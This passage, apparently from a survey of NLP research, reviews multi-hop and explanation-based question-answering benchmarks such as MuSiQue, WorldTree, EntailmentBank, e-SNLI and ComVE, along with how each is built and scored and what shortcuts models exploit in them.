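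Wolfson and colleagues score a system's decomposition of a question against the annotator's, without requiring the system to answer the question. Besides exact match, they measure which words the system kept, added and removed, and they compute graph edit distance. This treats the steps as points and the references between them as links, and counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Their best model matched the reference exactly for only 15.7% of the standard decompositions in the test set, but a manual check of 100 of its outputs found 54% correct. For "How many objects other than cylinders are there?", the reference removes the cylinders and counts what is left, while the model's decomposition counts everything and subtracts the number of cylinders.

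Decompositions also made it easier to search for evidence. In HotpotQA's full-wiki setting, a system that searched once per step found both gold paragraphs for 59.2% of questions, up from 46.3%. The answer to the first step supplies the bridge entity, which the system can then search for by name. Answer F1 rose from 43.3 to 52.4 with human decompositions and to 49.3 with the model's own. But *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) notes that Break has no gold answers for the intermediate steps, so the dataset can't show which step a system got wrong.

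Break's restricted vocabulary works only if the question's wording reveals the steps. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a dataset of questions whose wording doesn't reveal them. To answer "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?", a reader has to work out what the battery is made of, at what temperature that material melts and whether a microwave gets that hot. Neither materials nor temperatures appear in the question. Geva and colleagues call a question implicit if describing its steps requires new content words, which is almost the same rule that Break uses.

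StrategyQA's question writers received a single term, such as "silk", and a required answer of yes or no, but no passage to borrow wording from. A program rejected a question if at least four of five fixed models answered it correctly, or if all three models that were repeatedly retrained on the new questions answered it correctly. This removed more than half of the questions. Other workers broke the remaining 2,780 into steps and found Wikipedia paragraphs for each step. Experts judged 81% of a sample to be both implicit and multi-step.

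The main score is the accuracy of the yes/no answer, and there is a separate score for how many gold paragraphs a system retrieves:

| Test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Always giving the more common answer | 53.9% |
| Best baseline, question only | 63.6% |
| Same model with retrieved paragraphs | 63.6% |
| Same model with gold paragraphs | 70.7% |
| With gold paragraphs and gold decomposition | 72.0% |
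| Experts with access to Wikipedia | 87% |

Retrieval didn't help, probably because the top ten retrieved paragraphs included only 17% of the gold paragraphs. Even when given perfect evidence and a perfect plan, the model scored 15 points below people. Because each question has only two possible answers, a model that gets every step wrong will still answer about half the questions correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether the steps are right.

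The annotations also suggest that a plan may be a fairer reference than a list of paragraphs. When Geva and colleagues had two workers decompose the same question, 44 of 50 pairs followed the same line of reasoning. Workers agreed much less when they looked for evidence for the same step. On average, both workers chose only 43% of the paragraphs that either chose.

### Building MuSiQue from single-hop questions

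Whereas HotpotQA's writers started from pairs of articles, Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue (2022) by joining simple questions so that each depended on the one before. This let them test every link:

1. Collect single-hop questions from five existing datasets based on Wikipedia.
2. Join two questions if the answer to the first is an entity named in the second. A question about where Billy Giles died can lead to one about the currency used there.
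3. Discard the pair if a model can answer the second question without knowing the answer to the first.
4. Combine the surviving pairs into longer structures of two to four hops. Some are simple chains, and in others two branches meet.
5. Divide the data so that the training and test questions have as little material in common as possible.
6. Have people write each structure as one question, such as "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?"
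7. Add distractors to make 20 paragraphs in total. These come from paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions in the collection, so they look like plausible evidence.

The result was about 25,000 questions, each with its sub-questions, intermediate answers and one supporting paragraph per hop. Trivedi and colleagues compared the dataset with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, using about 20,000 training questions from each and the same group of workers to measure human performance. The table gives answer F1:

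| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best multi-hop model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Gap between people and the best model | 9.6 | 3.4 | 28.2 |
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that never sees the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |

The 50.1 for 2WikiMultiHopQA is remarkable because the model wasn't given the question. It also identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0. Generating questions from templates evidently leaves patterns in the choice of paragraphs that a model can learn.

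Trivedi and colleagues also tested individual construction steps by leaving them out. Without the filter in step 3, the single-paragraph model scored 59.2, close to the 60.6 of a model given all the paragraphs together. With an ordinary random split instead of step 5, the single-paragraph model scored 85.1, and the model that was not given the question scored 69.5. Much of the apparent reasoning on a carelessly split dataset can therefore be memory of the training questions.

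The model that was not given the question found the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the 20 paragraphs included distractors from Wikipedia at large, but its F1 was 0 when the distractors came from the question collection.

A stricter version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with an unanswerable version that lacks some of the evidence. As with the transformed HotpotQA, a system gets no credit unless it labels both versions correctly. This lowered the best model's test score from 52.3 to 34.8 and the single-paragraph model's from 35.7 to 2.3.

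### A chain that models may not follow

MuSiQue's construction ensures that each question has a connected chain of evidence whose links the filtering models could not skip, but not that another model will follow the chain. Trivedi and colleagues applied their earlier test for disconnected reasoning to a model that selects a few paragraphs and then answers. On HotpotQA, disconnected reasoning could account for 68.8 of the model's 74.9 points. On MuSiQue, it could account for 37.8 of 47.3 points, which is still 80% of the score.

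Scores by number of hops also suggest that models may reach their answers in different ways. A model that explicitly split each question into parts and answered them in order had an F1 of 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. This is roughly the decline expected if each step has about a three-in-four chance of success. A model that read everything at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops. Its errors should also have accumulated if it had been working through the steps.

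Working out the steps was only part of the difficulty. Giving the step-by-step model the correct steps for each question raised its F1 by 9.4 points, to about 59, still 19 points below the human score.

MuSiQue's answers are also copied from the text, so a model can still find one by ruling out the other candidates. MoreHopQA (2024) adds a step, such as a calculation, to existing multi-hop questions, so the model has to generate an answer that may not appear in the paragraphs. This makes it harder to guess from the expected answer type, but a model that reached the original answer by a shortcut can still perform the added step correctly.

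Researchers often leave MuSiQue's detailed annotations out of the score. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains models on MuSiQue's decompositions, but at test time the models answer each question directly and are scored only on whether the short answer matches exactly.

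## Science exam questions explained by many facts, 2018 to 2021

A typical MuSiQue question names the facts to look up, such as where a man died and which currency people use there. School science questions usually describe a situation and ask what happened or why, but they rarely state the law of nature needed to answer. In one exam question, a student leaves an ice cube on a plate in the sun and finds only water ten minutes later. The test-taker must decide whether the process was condensation, evaporation, freezing or melting. The question does not mention that sunlight warms objects or that heat melts solids. The reader has to supply both facts, which makes the reasoning abstractive.

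Most people supply the background facts behind a science exam answer without noticing. An explanation assembled by a program and scored by a benchmark has to state those facts, so it is usually longer than the two or three sentences that support a HotpotQA answer.

### Explanation graphs in WorldTree

For WorldTree, Jansen and colleagues wrote explanations for 1,680 multiple-choice questions from US science exams for third to fifth grade. They left out about a fifth of their original questions because these required spatial, mathematical or other specialized knowledge that did not suit the format.

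Each explanation is a set of facts from a shared store of 4,950 short sentences. The sentences are rows in 62 tables, each covering one kind of relation, such as what a thing is made of or what it causes. Annotators searched the store for the facts they needed and added any that were missing. The explanations contain 6.3 facts on average and as many as 16.

Every fact has to share a word with the question, the answer or another fact in the explanation. These shared words are the links in the explanation graph. Annotators also labeled the role of each fact:

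- Central facts state the science that the question tests.
- Grounding facts connect the general terms in central facts to the particular things in the question.
- Lexical glue connects facts that use different words for the same idea.

A fourth label, background, marks extra information that the inference does not need.

The explanation for the ice cube question has eleven facts. Slightly reworded and put in a readable order, they are:

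| | Fact | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Being in the sun means being in the sunlight | Lexical glue |
| 2 | The sun is a source of light called sunlight | Central |
| 3 | An object in the sunlight absorbs solar energy | Central |
| 4 | An object that absorbs solar energy increases in temperature | Central |
| 5 | Adding heat means increasing temperature | Lexical glue |
| 6 | Heat means heat energy | Lexical glue |
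| 7 | Melting means changing from a solid into a liquid by adding heat energy | Central |
| 8 | An ice cube is a kind of solid | Grounding |
| 9 | Water is a kind of liquid | Grounding |
| 10 | Between −273°C and 0°C, water is in a solid state called ice | Central |
| 11 | Melting is a kind of process | Central |

Facts 1 to 4 establish that the ice cube gets warmer, and facts 5 to 7 connect warming to melting. Facts 8 and 9 apply the definition of melting to the ice cube and the water. A person would hardly need facts 5 and 6, but a program that links facts by shared words needs them to get from "temperature" to "heat energy". WorldTree does not record this order, or which facts combine to produce each conclusion.

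Each annotator trained for about 60 hours, then spent 5 to 10 minutes writing each explanation, and review took about 5 more minutes. Jansen and colleagues found it hard to measure agreement between annotators, because a question can have many correct explanations and people differ in how much detail they include. They instead aimed for consistency by showing annotators earlier explanations of similar questions and having a second person review each new one. Consistent explanations are easier for a model to learn from, but the alternatives annotators didn't choose are still correct.

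### Ranking facts in the TextGraphs competition

*TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* (Jansen and Ustalov, 2019) describes the TextGraphs workshop's competition based on WorldTree. Systems received each question with its correct answer and had to rank all 4,950 facts so that those in the gold explanation came first. The score was mean average precision (MAP), as in answer sentence selection. There were 902 explained questions for training and 541 for testing.

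The baseline ranked facts by the words they shared with the question and answer, giving rarer words more weight. For the ice cube question, it ranked the eleven gold facts 1, 7, 18, 53, 102, 384, 408, 858, 860, 3,778 and 3,956, for an average precision of 0.149. The baseline's top 20 also included the melting point of iron and the fact that plate tectonics is a kind of process.

Over the whole test set, the baseline's MAP was 0.296. Four teams entered, and all of them beat it, with scores from 0.394 to 0.563. One team raised its score from 0.402 to 0.477 after the deadline. The table compares the baseline with the winner according to how many content words a gold fact shares with the question and answer:

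| Gold facts | Baseline MAP | Winner's MAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.296 | 0.563 |
| Two or more shared words | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| One shared word | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| No shared words | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Jansen and Ustalov consider the last row a strong indicator of multi-hop inference, because a model must go through another fact to reach one that shares no words with the question. But a model could also learn from the training explanations which facts usually accompany a topic. About 1,500 of WorldTree's facts occur in more than one explanation, so a model might rank "heat means heat energy" highly for any question about melting without using other facts to reach it.

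The winning system, which combined two models based on BERT, makes this explanation more likely. One model scored each fact separately and reached a MAP of 0.56 on the development set by itself. The other scored short chains of facts and did slightly worse. The comparison was uneven, though, because chains took so much computation that the team could start them from only 25 or 50 facts per question. Models could therefore achieve most of the improvement over the baseline without looking at two facts together, just as they could answer many HotpotQA questions that way.

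Incomplete gold explanations also affected the scores. For 14 questions, Jansen and Ustalov had every fact that any system ranked in its top 20 rated by hand for relevance. Of the winning system's top five facts, 49% were in the gold explanation and another 20% were highly relevant but missing from it. One question is how being green helps a grass snake, and the answer is that the snake can hide when threatened. The gold explanation includes the fact that prey use camouflage to hide from predators, but not the fact that camouflage is an adaptation for hiding in an environment.

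Counting highly relevant facts as well as gold facts changed the order of the teams. The winner had the largest share of gold facts in its top ten (34%), but two other teams had larger shares of gold and highly relevant facts combined (55% and 52%, compared with the winner's 51%). Fourteen questions are too few to name a different winner, but the official ranking evidently depended in part on which useful facts the annotators happened to choose.

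### Semantic drift

Linking facts by shared words is unreliable. It works for "a fly is a kind of insect" and "an insect has six legs", which together help identify an insect. But in the question about which feature would help a tree survive a forest fire, the word "tree" leads both to a useful fact, that a tree is a living thing, and to an irrelevant one, that trees require sunlight to survive. Researchers call it semantic drift when a chain of facts linked by imperfect signals, such as shared words, strays from the question.

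Drift gets worse as chains get longer. If each link were right four times out of five, a chain of six facts, which has five links, would stay on topic only about a third of the time. The average WorldTree explanation has six facts, but Jansen and Ustalov report that systems typically gain 1% to 5% from combining two facts, sometimes gain a little more from a third, and get worse beyond that.

Drift is probably less of a problem when the link is a name. Few sentences mention Thom Yorke, and most of them are about the same man, whereas words such as "heat" and "water" occur in facts on many topics. A random hop is also much more likely to reach a useful fact in a small collection of science sentences than in Wikipedia, so a system can seem good at chaining facts because it searches an easy collection. Jansen and Ustalov warn that measuring how often random hops succeed takes a lot of manual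 work, which makes it hard to tell how much of a system's score comes from its method.

### OpenBookQA and QASC

Two other science datasets involve shorter explanations. OpenBookQA (2018) supplies one core science fact for each question, and the reader must find the rest. For "Can a suit of armor conduct electricity?", the supplied fact may be that metals conduct electricity, but the reader still needs to know that armor is made of metal. The dataset has no complete explanations, so it can't be used to score the missing part.

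QASC (2020) has 9,980 questions, each written so that two facts from a collection of about 17 million sentences combine to give the answer. One question asks what can cause a forest fire, and the answer is static electricity. The two facts are that static electricity can cause sparks and that sparks can start a forest fire. Sparks link the two facts but aren't mentioned in the question, so a system has to find that link as well as the facts. QASC supplies one gold pair of facts per question.

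Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, suspected that one gold pair was too few, and built eQASC to include others. For each question and its correct answer, a program collected up to ten candidate chains:

1. Search the 17 million sentences for 20 facts that match the question and answer.
2. For each of these, find four more facts. Each must share one word with the first fact that is not in the question or answer, and one word with the question or answer that is not in the first fact.
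3. Keep pairs that mention part of the question and part of the answer.
4. Rank the pairs by their search scores and keep the top ten.

Three crowd workers judged whether each of the 98,780 chains was a reasonable argument for the answer. About 26% were valid by majority vote. In the test set, questions with at least one valid chain had about three on average, so a system scored against a single gold chain could lose marks for a correct explanation on many questions. Two workers agreed on whether a chain was valid only 74% of the time, and Jhamtani and Clark counted chains without a majority as invalid.

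They then trained a BERT model on these labels to pick the best chain for each test question. Its first choice was valid for 55% of the questions, compared with 47% for the search program's first choice. No model could have scored above 76%, because none of the ten candidates was valid for the other 24%. Finding the facts was a bigger obstacle than recognizing a good chain, since adding QASC's gold chain to the candidates raised the success rate of a variant of the model from 54% to 82%.

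Jansen and Ustalov cite a 2019 system based on the language model RoBERTa that answered 90% of elementary science exam questions correctly. It is fairer to compare this score with the TextGraphs results, which come from the same kind of question, than with the 76% for QASC. Even when given the correct answer, the best TextGraphs system had only two gold facts in its top four or so. The 76% is the share of QASC questions for which a search program, also given the correct answer, found at least one valid chain, so the difference between 90% and 76% does not measure how many correct answers lack an explanation.

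For the variant with the 54% success rate, Jhamtani and Clark replaced repeated noun phrases with letters, leaving only the form of each chain. The forest fire example became "X can cause Y" and "Y can start Z", therefore "X can cause Z". Scores hardly fell, which suggests that chains look valid largely because of their pattern. But the pattern can mislead. Workers accepted the argument that cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells, therefore proteins are in nuclei. They rejected the same argument about smog, that smog contains ozone and particulates are in smog, therefore particulates are in ozone, because its conclusion is false. Neither conclusion follows from its premises. The workers apparently accepted the first argument because its conclusion is true, so the labels partly measure whether a chain's conclusion is believable.

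Jhamtani and Clark also labeled the top two chains for each OpenBookQA test question, drawn from the QASC sentences. Only 9.5% of the 998 chains were valid, so at most 95 of about 500 questions had one. QASC was not designed for these questions, but the result gives an idea of how hard it is to find the facts that OpenBookQA leaves out.

### Trees that derive new conclusions

A set of facts doesn't show how they combine, and an eQASC chain combines only two. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset that records every step in combining the facts as a tree. The root is the hypothesis, a statement that merges the question and answer, and the leaves are the facts that support it. The nodes between them are intermediate conclusions, new sentences that follow from the ones below them.

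One hypothesis is that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. It rests on three facts:

- A: The northern hemisphere is a kind of hemisphere of Earth.
- B: A hemisphere of Earth is a kind of place.
- C: A place in summer has the most sunlight.

A tree for it could have two steps:

1. A and B → the northern hemisphere is a kind of place.
2. This conclusion and C → the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer.

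Each step must be an entailment, which here means a conclusion that a person would typically draw, not a strict logical proof. Three trained annotators built 1,840 trees from WorldTree facts, adding facts where necessary and spending about 20 minutes on each tree. The trees have 3.2 steps on average, but half have one or two, and the largest has 17. In a sample of 100 steps, about a third applied a scientific rule to a particular case. Others replaced one term with another, as when a rule about reflective objects becomes a rule about mirrors.

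Dalvi and colleagues defined three tasks of increasing difficulty. In all of them, the system receives the hypothesis and has to build the tree:

- Task 1 supplies exactly the leaves of the gold tree.
- Task 2 adds distractors, for a total of about 30 sentences.
- Task 3 supplies only the full collection of facts, which the system has to search.

A program scores the system's tree against the gold tree in three ways. The leaf score is the F1 for choosing the right facts. The step score counts a step as correct only if it combines exactly the same inputs as a gold step. The intermediate-conclusion score uses BLEURT, a trained model, to estimate whether each new sentence is close enough in meaning to the matching gold sentence. A tree counts as entirely correct only if it has no errors.

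The researchers trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to write trees as text. They called the result EntailmentWriter:

| Task | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Intermediate F1 | Entirely correct trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: gold leaves only | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
| 2: with distractors | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
| 3: full collection | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

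Even with distractors, the model still chose most of the right facts. Its performance collapsed in Task 3 partly because the 25 sentences returned by the search program included, on average, only 66% of the gold leaves, and a single missing leaf makes a perfect tree impossible.

The share of perfect trees also depends heavily on the smallest ones. In Task 2, the model got 79% of the one-step trees right, 18% of the two-step trees, and none with five or more steps. Of its 87 perfect trees, 69 had a single step. A one-step tree has no intermediate conclusions, so building it only requires choosing the right facts. The model built perfect trees for 18 (7%) of the 253 questions whose gold trees had at least two steps.

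Task 1 does not even require a program to choose among facts. A program that always joined all the supplied facts in one step would reproduce every one-step gold tree. Since 87 of the 340 test questions have such trees, it would score about 26% without deriving anything, not far below the trained model's 35%.

When Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect trees, they found 30 correct and 13 nearly correct. Many of the bad steps repeated an input sentence as the conclusion. Others relied on a fact that was in the input but not in the step. In one tree about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model chose the right facts but concluded that the person outside could see in, the opposite of the answer it was supposed to explain.

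### Later results on entailment trees

*SEER* (2024) trains a smaller version of T5 by reinforcement learning. A step earns 1 point if it matches the gold tree and loses 1 if it is wrong, but loses only half a point if it is merely unnecessary. The table gives the percentage of entirely correct trees:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EntailmentWriter (11 billion parameters) | 35.3 | 25.6 | 2.9 |
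| NLProofS | 38.9 | 33.3 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4, best of three prompting methods | – | – | 11.0 |
| SEER | 40.6 | 34.7 | 12.9 |

SEER found exactly the right leaves for 13.8% of the Task 3 questions, and nearly all of those trees were entirely correct. In Task 1, where every tree starts with the right leaves, only 40.6% of trees were entirely correct. The Task 3 questions for which SEER found all the right leaves therefore probably had small, easy trees.

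GPT-4 came close to SEER without special training, but prompted models also scored low in other tests. Zheng, Malon and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs*, showed GPT-4 three example trees and asked it to reason step by step. Its F1 on EntailmentBank was 0.295 for evidence and 0.128 for proof steps. Choosing examples with a similar structure, along with other changes to the search, raised these to 0.355 and 0.181. Scores fell steeply with depth and were close to zero at depth 7, though few test questions were that deep. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems whose proofs are more often simple chains, GPT-4's proof F1 was 0.806 with the same prompting. GPT-4 could evidently write a proof in the required format, so its low scores on EntailmentBank must have other causes.

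Training on trees still helps newer models. *Natural Logic at the Core* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains on EntailmentBank from a reward that depends on the logical relations between sentences, rather than a fixed reward for each step. In *From Sentences to Proof Trees* (2026), a language model fine-tuned to write proofs did better than every prompting method tested. The GPT-4 version in the SEER comparison dates from 2023, so its 11% is a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

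These scores don't measure how well a system would answer the question, because the hypothesis already contains the correct answer. EntailmentBankQA, a later version of the task, replaces the hypothesis with the question and its answer options, and the system chooses an answer using the tree it builds. SEER chose correctly 92.7% of the time in Task 1 and 85.6% in Task 2. The facts supplied in Task 1 presumably support the correct option, which gives much of the answer away. *Entailer* (2022) instead trains a model on single steps from EntailmentBank and applies it unchanged to questions from other datasets.

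### Valid trees that score zero

The three facts about the northern hemisphere also support a different tree. B and C imply that a hemisphere of Earth has the most sunlight when it is in summer, and adding A gives the same hypothesis. Both trees are valid and have the same leaves. But no step in the second tree has the same inputs as a step in the first, so if the first is the gold tree, the second gets a step F1 of 0 and counts as incorrect. The same happens if a system combines A, B and C in a single step.

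Dalvi and colleagues tried to limit this problem with scoring that ignores the order of steps and accepts rewordings of intermediate conclusions. For Task 3, they also removed facts similar to the gold leaves from the collection, so that a system would be less likely to find an alternative tree. When they checked 50 Task 1 trees by hand, they judged 58% entirely correct, compared with about 35% by automatic scoring. With a sample of 50, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, but automatic scoring clearly still marked many valid trees wrong.

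The same problem may affect the SEER results. On grade-school mathematics problems from the STREET benchmark, GPT-4 gave the right answer 94% of the time but matched the gold reasoning graph only 10% of the time. *SEER* attributes the low match rate to hallucination. That may be part of the reason, but a model that is right so often has probably also found valid solutions that the annotators did not include.

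### Judging explanations without a gold tree

One alternative is to judge each step separately. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference* (2024) treats a step as an argument for its conclusion and applies three criteria from informal logic: the premises should be relevant to the conclusion, acceptable in themselves and sufficient together. Experts made more than 1,000 judgements using these criteria. Nearly all models trained on earlier entailment datasets did worse than people at the same task, as did GPT models. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing newer scoring methods, with three experts rating the logic, clarity and coherence of 150 EntailmentBank explanations.

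Experts are too expensive for routine scoring, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *InteGround*, tested whether models could tell if a set of facts was enough to establish an EntailmentBank hypothesis. Some sets were complete, some had extra facts and some lacked at least one gold fact. The table gives the percentage that each judge classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%:

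| Judge | Complete | With extra facts | Incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 97.1 | 34.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 84.1 | 67.9 |
| Best small entailment classifier | 87.1 | 87.1 | 79.4 |

GPT-4o accepted about two thirds of the incomplete sets. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps with their own knowledge. On MuSiQue, where the missing facts concern particular people and places, GPT-4o correctly rejected 84.2% of incomplete sets. Missing science facts are much easier to fill in, and sometimes a judge is arguably right to fill them in. Most adults would accept the argument about summer sunlight without being told that a hemisphere is a kind of place. The trees are meant to include everything a young child would need, so a set that is incomplete by that standard can still be sufficient for anyone else.

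Cheng and colleagues also found this knowledge useful in searching for evidence. Across their four datasets, breaking a hypothesis into parts improved the search only a little. Having the model guess which missing premises would complete the argument, and then searching for them, improved it more consistently.

A theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs, can't fill gaps in this way. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) had language models translate explanations into logic and passed them to a prover. If the prover found no proof, the language model drafted one step by step, and the first step that failed showed where the explanation needed a new or better fact. The model then rewrote the explanation and tried again, up to ten times. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, rewriting raised the number of explanations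 the prover accepted from 17 to 90 out of 100 for QASC, and from 7 to 73 out of 100 for WorldTree.

Some of the initial failures must come from translating sentences into logic, because the same model got only 3 of the 100 explanations accepted with an earlier translation method. Others probably occur because people leave facts unstated. The explanation for the ice cube, for example, omits the fact that its temperature rose above 0°C. The low starting figures therefore don't mean that 93% of WorldTree's explanations are bad.

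A proof can also rest on a false premise. An overly broad translation might turn a sentence about some animals into the claim that all animals are mammals, and a prover could then use valid steps to derive a correct answer from that claim. Quan and colleagues therefore use the language model to check whether such claims are true, which brings back some of the reliance on parametric knowledge that the prover was meant to avoid.

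## Commonsense explanations written in free text, 2018 to 2021

WorldTree's annotators could build their explanations from a store of about 5,000 science facts. No such store covers everyday life, and a commonsense question usually has no passage that contains the reason for its answer. For example, "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" conflicts with a sentence in which the dog runs around his yard. Highlighting "track" and "yard" locates the conflict but doesn't explain it. Wiegreffe and Marasović quote an annotator's free-text explanation: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Free text is also generally easier to read than highlighted words.

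### Half a million explanations in e-SNLI

The sentences about the dog come from SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs for textual entailment, which isn't strictly question answering. A system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers explain the correct label of every pair.

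The workers first highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words and some others. The explanation had to make sense by itself, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women". Some workers put the two sentences into a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers used a program to find these explanations, which made up 11% of the total, and had them rewritten. They estimated the final error rate at 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment pairs. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis only repeats part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

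A model can label about 67% of SNLI pairs correctly without seeing the premise, because some words in the hypothesis give the label away ("sleeping", for instance, occurs mostly in contradictions). Camburu and colleagues also trained a hypothesis-only model to write explanations. On the first 100 test pairs, the hypothesis alone was enough for 66 correct labels but only about 7 correct explanations. These cues therefore rarely lead to a good explanation, but a model that sees both sentences could still use them to choose its label and work out the explanation separately.

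The researchers tried two designs. One predicted a label and then explained it. Its accuracy was 84.0%, the same as without explanations, but only 34.7% of its explanations were correct for the pairs it labeled correctly among the first 100 test pairs. The other wrote an explanation first, and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. Its better version wrote correct explanations 64.3% of the time, but label accuracy fell to 81.7%.

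### CoS-E and the accuracy of CommonsenseQA

*CommonsenseQA* (2018) introduced 12,247 multiple-choice questions built from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between concepts. The best model at the time answered 55.9% correctly. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected explanations for these questions in a dataset called Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E). One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A crowd worker who knew that the answer was "have fun" wrote: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Only one worker explained each question, and automatic checks required little more than four words that were not copied from the question or the options.

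Rajani and colleagues used CoS-E to train a system that explains before it answers, a forerunner of chain-of-thought reasoning. They trained the language model GPT to write an explanation from the question and its options, without telling it which option was correct. BERT then read the question and the explanation and chose an answer. On the development set, the explanations raised BERT's accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6%. On the test set, the system reached 64.7%, ten points above the previous best, which came from GPT answering by itself. Some of the gain may therefore be due to the change of model.

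The gain disappeared on a harder version of CommonsenseQA, which came out before the study was finished and had five options per question instead of three. On this version, BERT scored 55.7% with generated explanations and 56.7% without. In many of the questions BERT got wrong, the explanation contained the right answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) then rebuilt the system with the newer model T5 in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They tested it and three other ways of combining answers and explanations on the three-option questions, and none of the four changed T5's accuracy significantly. T5 may already have had most of the knowledge that GPT's explanations supplied to BERT.

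### Reasons for and against each option

CoS-E's light quality control left a lot of noise in its explanations. One question reads "A cat can't talk, but a cat can what?", with the options "sleep all day", "meow", "shed fur", "see king" and "live many years". Its explanation, quoted in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", which is true but irrelevant. According to Hase and colleagues, about 20% of the explanations in the version for five-option questions are copies of a few sentences unrelated to the question.

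ECQA (2021) replaced the CoS-E explanations with new ones that give reasons for the correct option and against the others. For the question about a cat, the explanation is that meowing is how a cat communicates, while sleeping all day, shedding fur and living many years are not. The reasons against the other options are essential here because cats do all of these things, so the fact that cats meow doesn't show why "meow" is the best answer. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) compares the two datasets on another question, where the CoS-E explanation just joins the question to its answer and the ECQA explanation adds background knowledge.

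ECQA's explanations can also be wrong. The one about the cat also states that a cat "cannot see the king", though nothing prevents it. Some of the errors come from CommonsenseQA itself, since *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration* notes that some questions have several correct or nearly identical options. An annotator who has to reject a correct option must invent a reason.

### Choosing a reason

Other datasets include questions whose answer is itself an explanation. *Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) contains 35,588 multiple-choice questions about passages from personal blogs. In one passage, the blogger needs someone's help with dressing, shoes and hair every morning. The question is about a possible reason, and the correct option is that the writer has a physical disability, which the passage never mentions. In ART, another such dataset, the answer is the most plausible explanation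 of two observations.

More than 83% of the correct answers do not appear in the passage. Huang and colleagues also encouraged the question writers to use the passage's words in the wrong options and avoid them in the right one. Simple word matching therefore scored 24.9%, no better than guessing among four options. The best model scored 68.4% and people scored 94.0%.

But other shortcuts remained. A BERT model scored 67.1% with the full input, 64.5% without the question, 55.9% without the passage and 40.3% with only the four options. Removing the question lowers the score so little partly because there are few kinds of question, such as those asking what happened next, and a model can often guess the kind from the passage and the options.

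In *Cosmos QA*, nobody has to justify the choice of an answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Does It Make Sense?*, asked for a justification directly. Their pilot dataset, Sen-Making, tests whether a system can recognize a statement that makes no sense and identify the main reason. A larger version, ComVE, has 11,997 examples and was the basis of a competition that Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) describe in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*. It had three parts:

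- Choose which of two statements makes no sense: "John put a turkey into a fridge" or "John put an elephant into the fridge".
- Choose the reason from three options. Here it is that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge. One of the wrong options is that an elephant cannot eat a fridge.
- Write the reason without seeing any options.

The best systems nearly matched people on the first two parts, with 97.0% against 99.1% for choosing the statement and 95.0% against 97.8% for choosing the reason. But systems could use a shortcut to choose the reason, because words such as "not" and "cannot" were about three times as common in correct reasons as in wrong ones in the training data. In the development and test data, these words were about 40% more common in correct reasons, which were also roughly 10% longer. Many question writers had also taken ideas from a public collection of commonsense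 sentences, and the top three systems in the first part used the same collection.

### Scoring a written reason

The organizers of ComVE scored the free text in its third part with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares an output with one or more reference texts. BLEU calculates what share of the output's words also occur in a reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for outputs that are too short.

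ComVE's references for the elephant are "An elephant is much bigger than a fridge", "A fridge is much smaller than an elephant" and "Most of the fridges aren't large enough to contain an elephant". Here is how two made-up outputs would score, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elephants are too large to fit inside refrigerators | 2/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |
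| An elephant is much smaller than a fridge | 8/8 | 7/7 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 76 |

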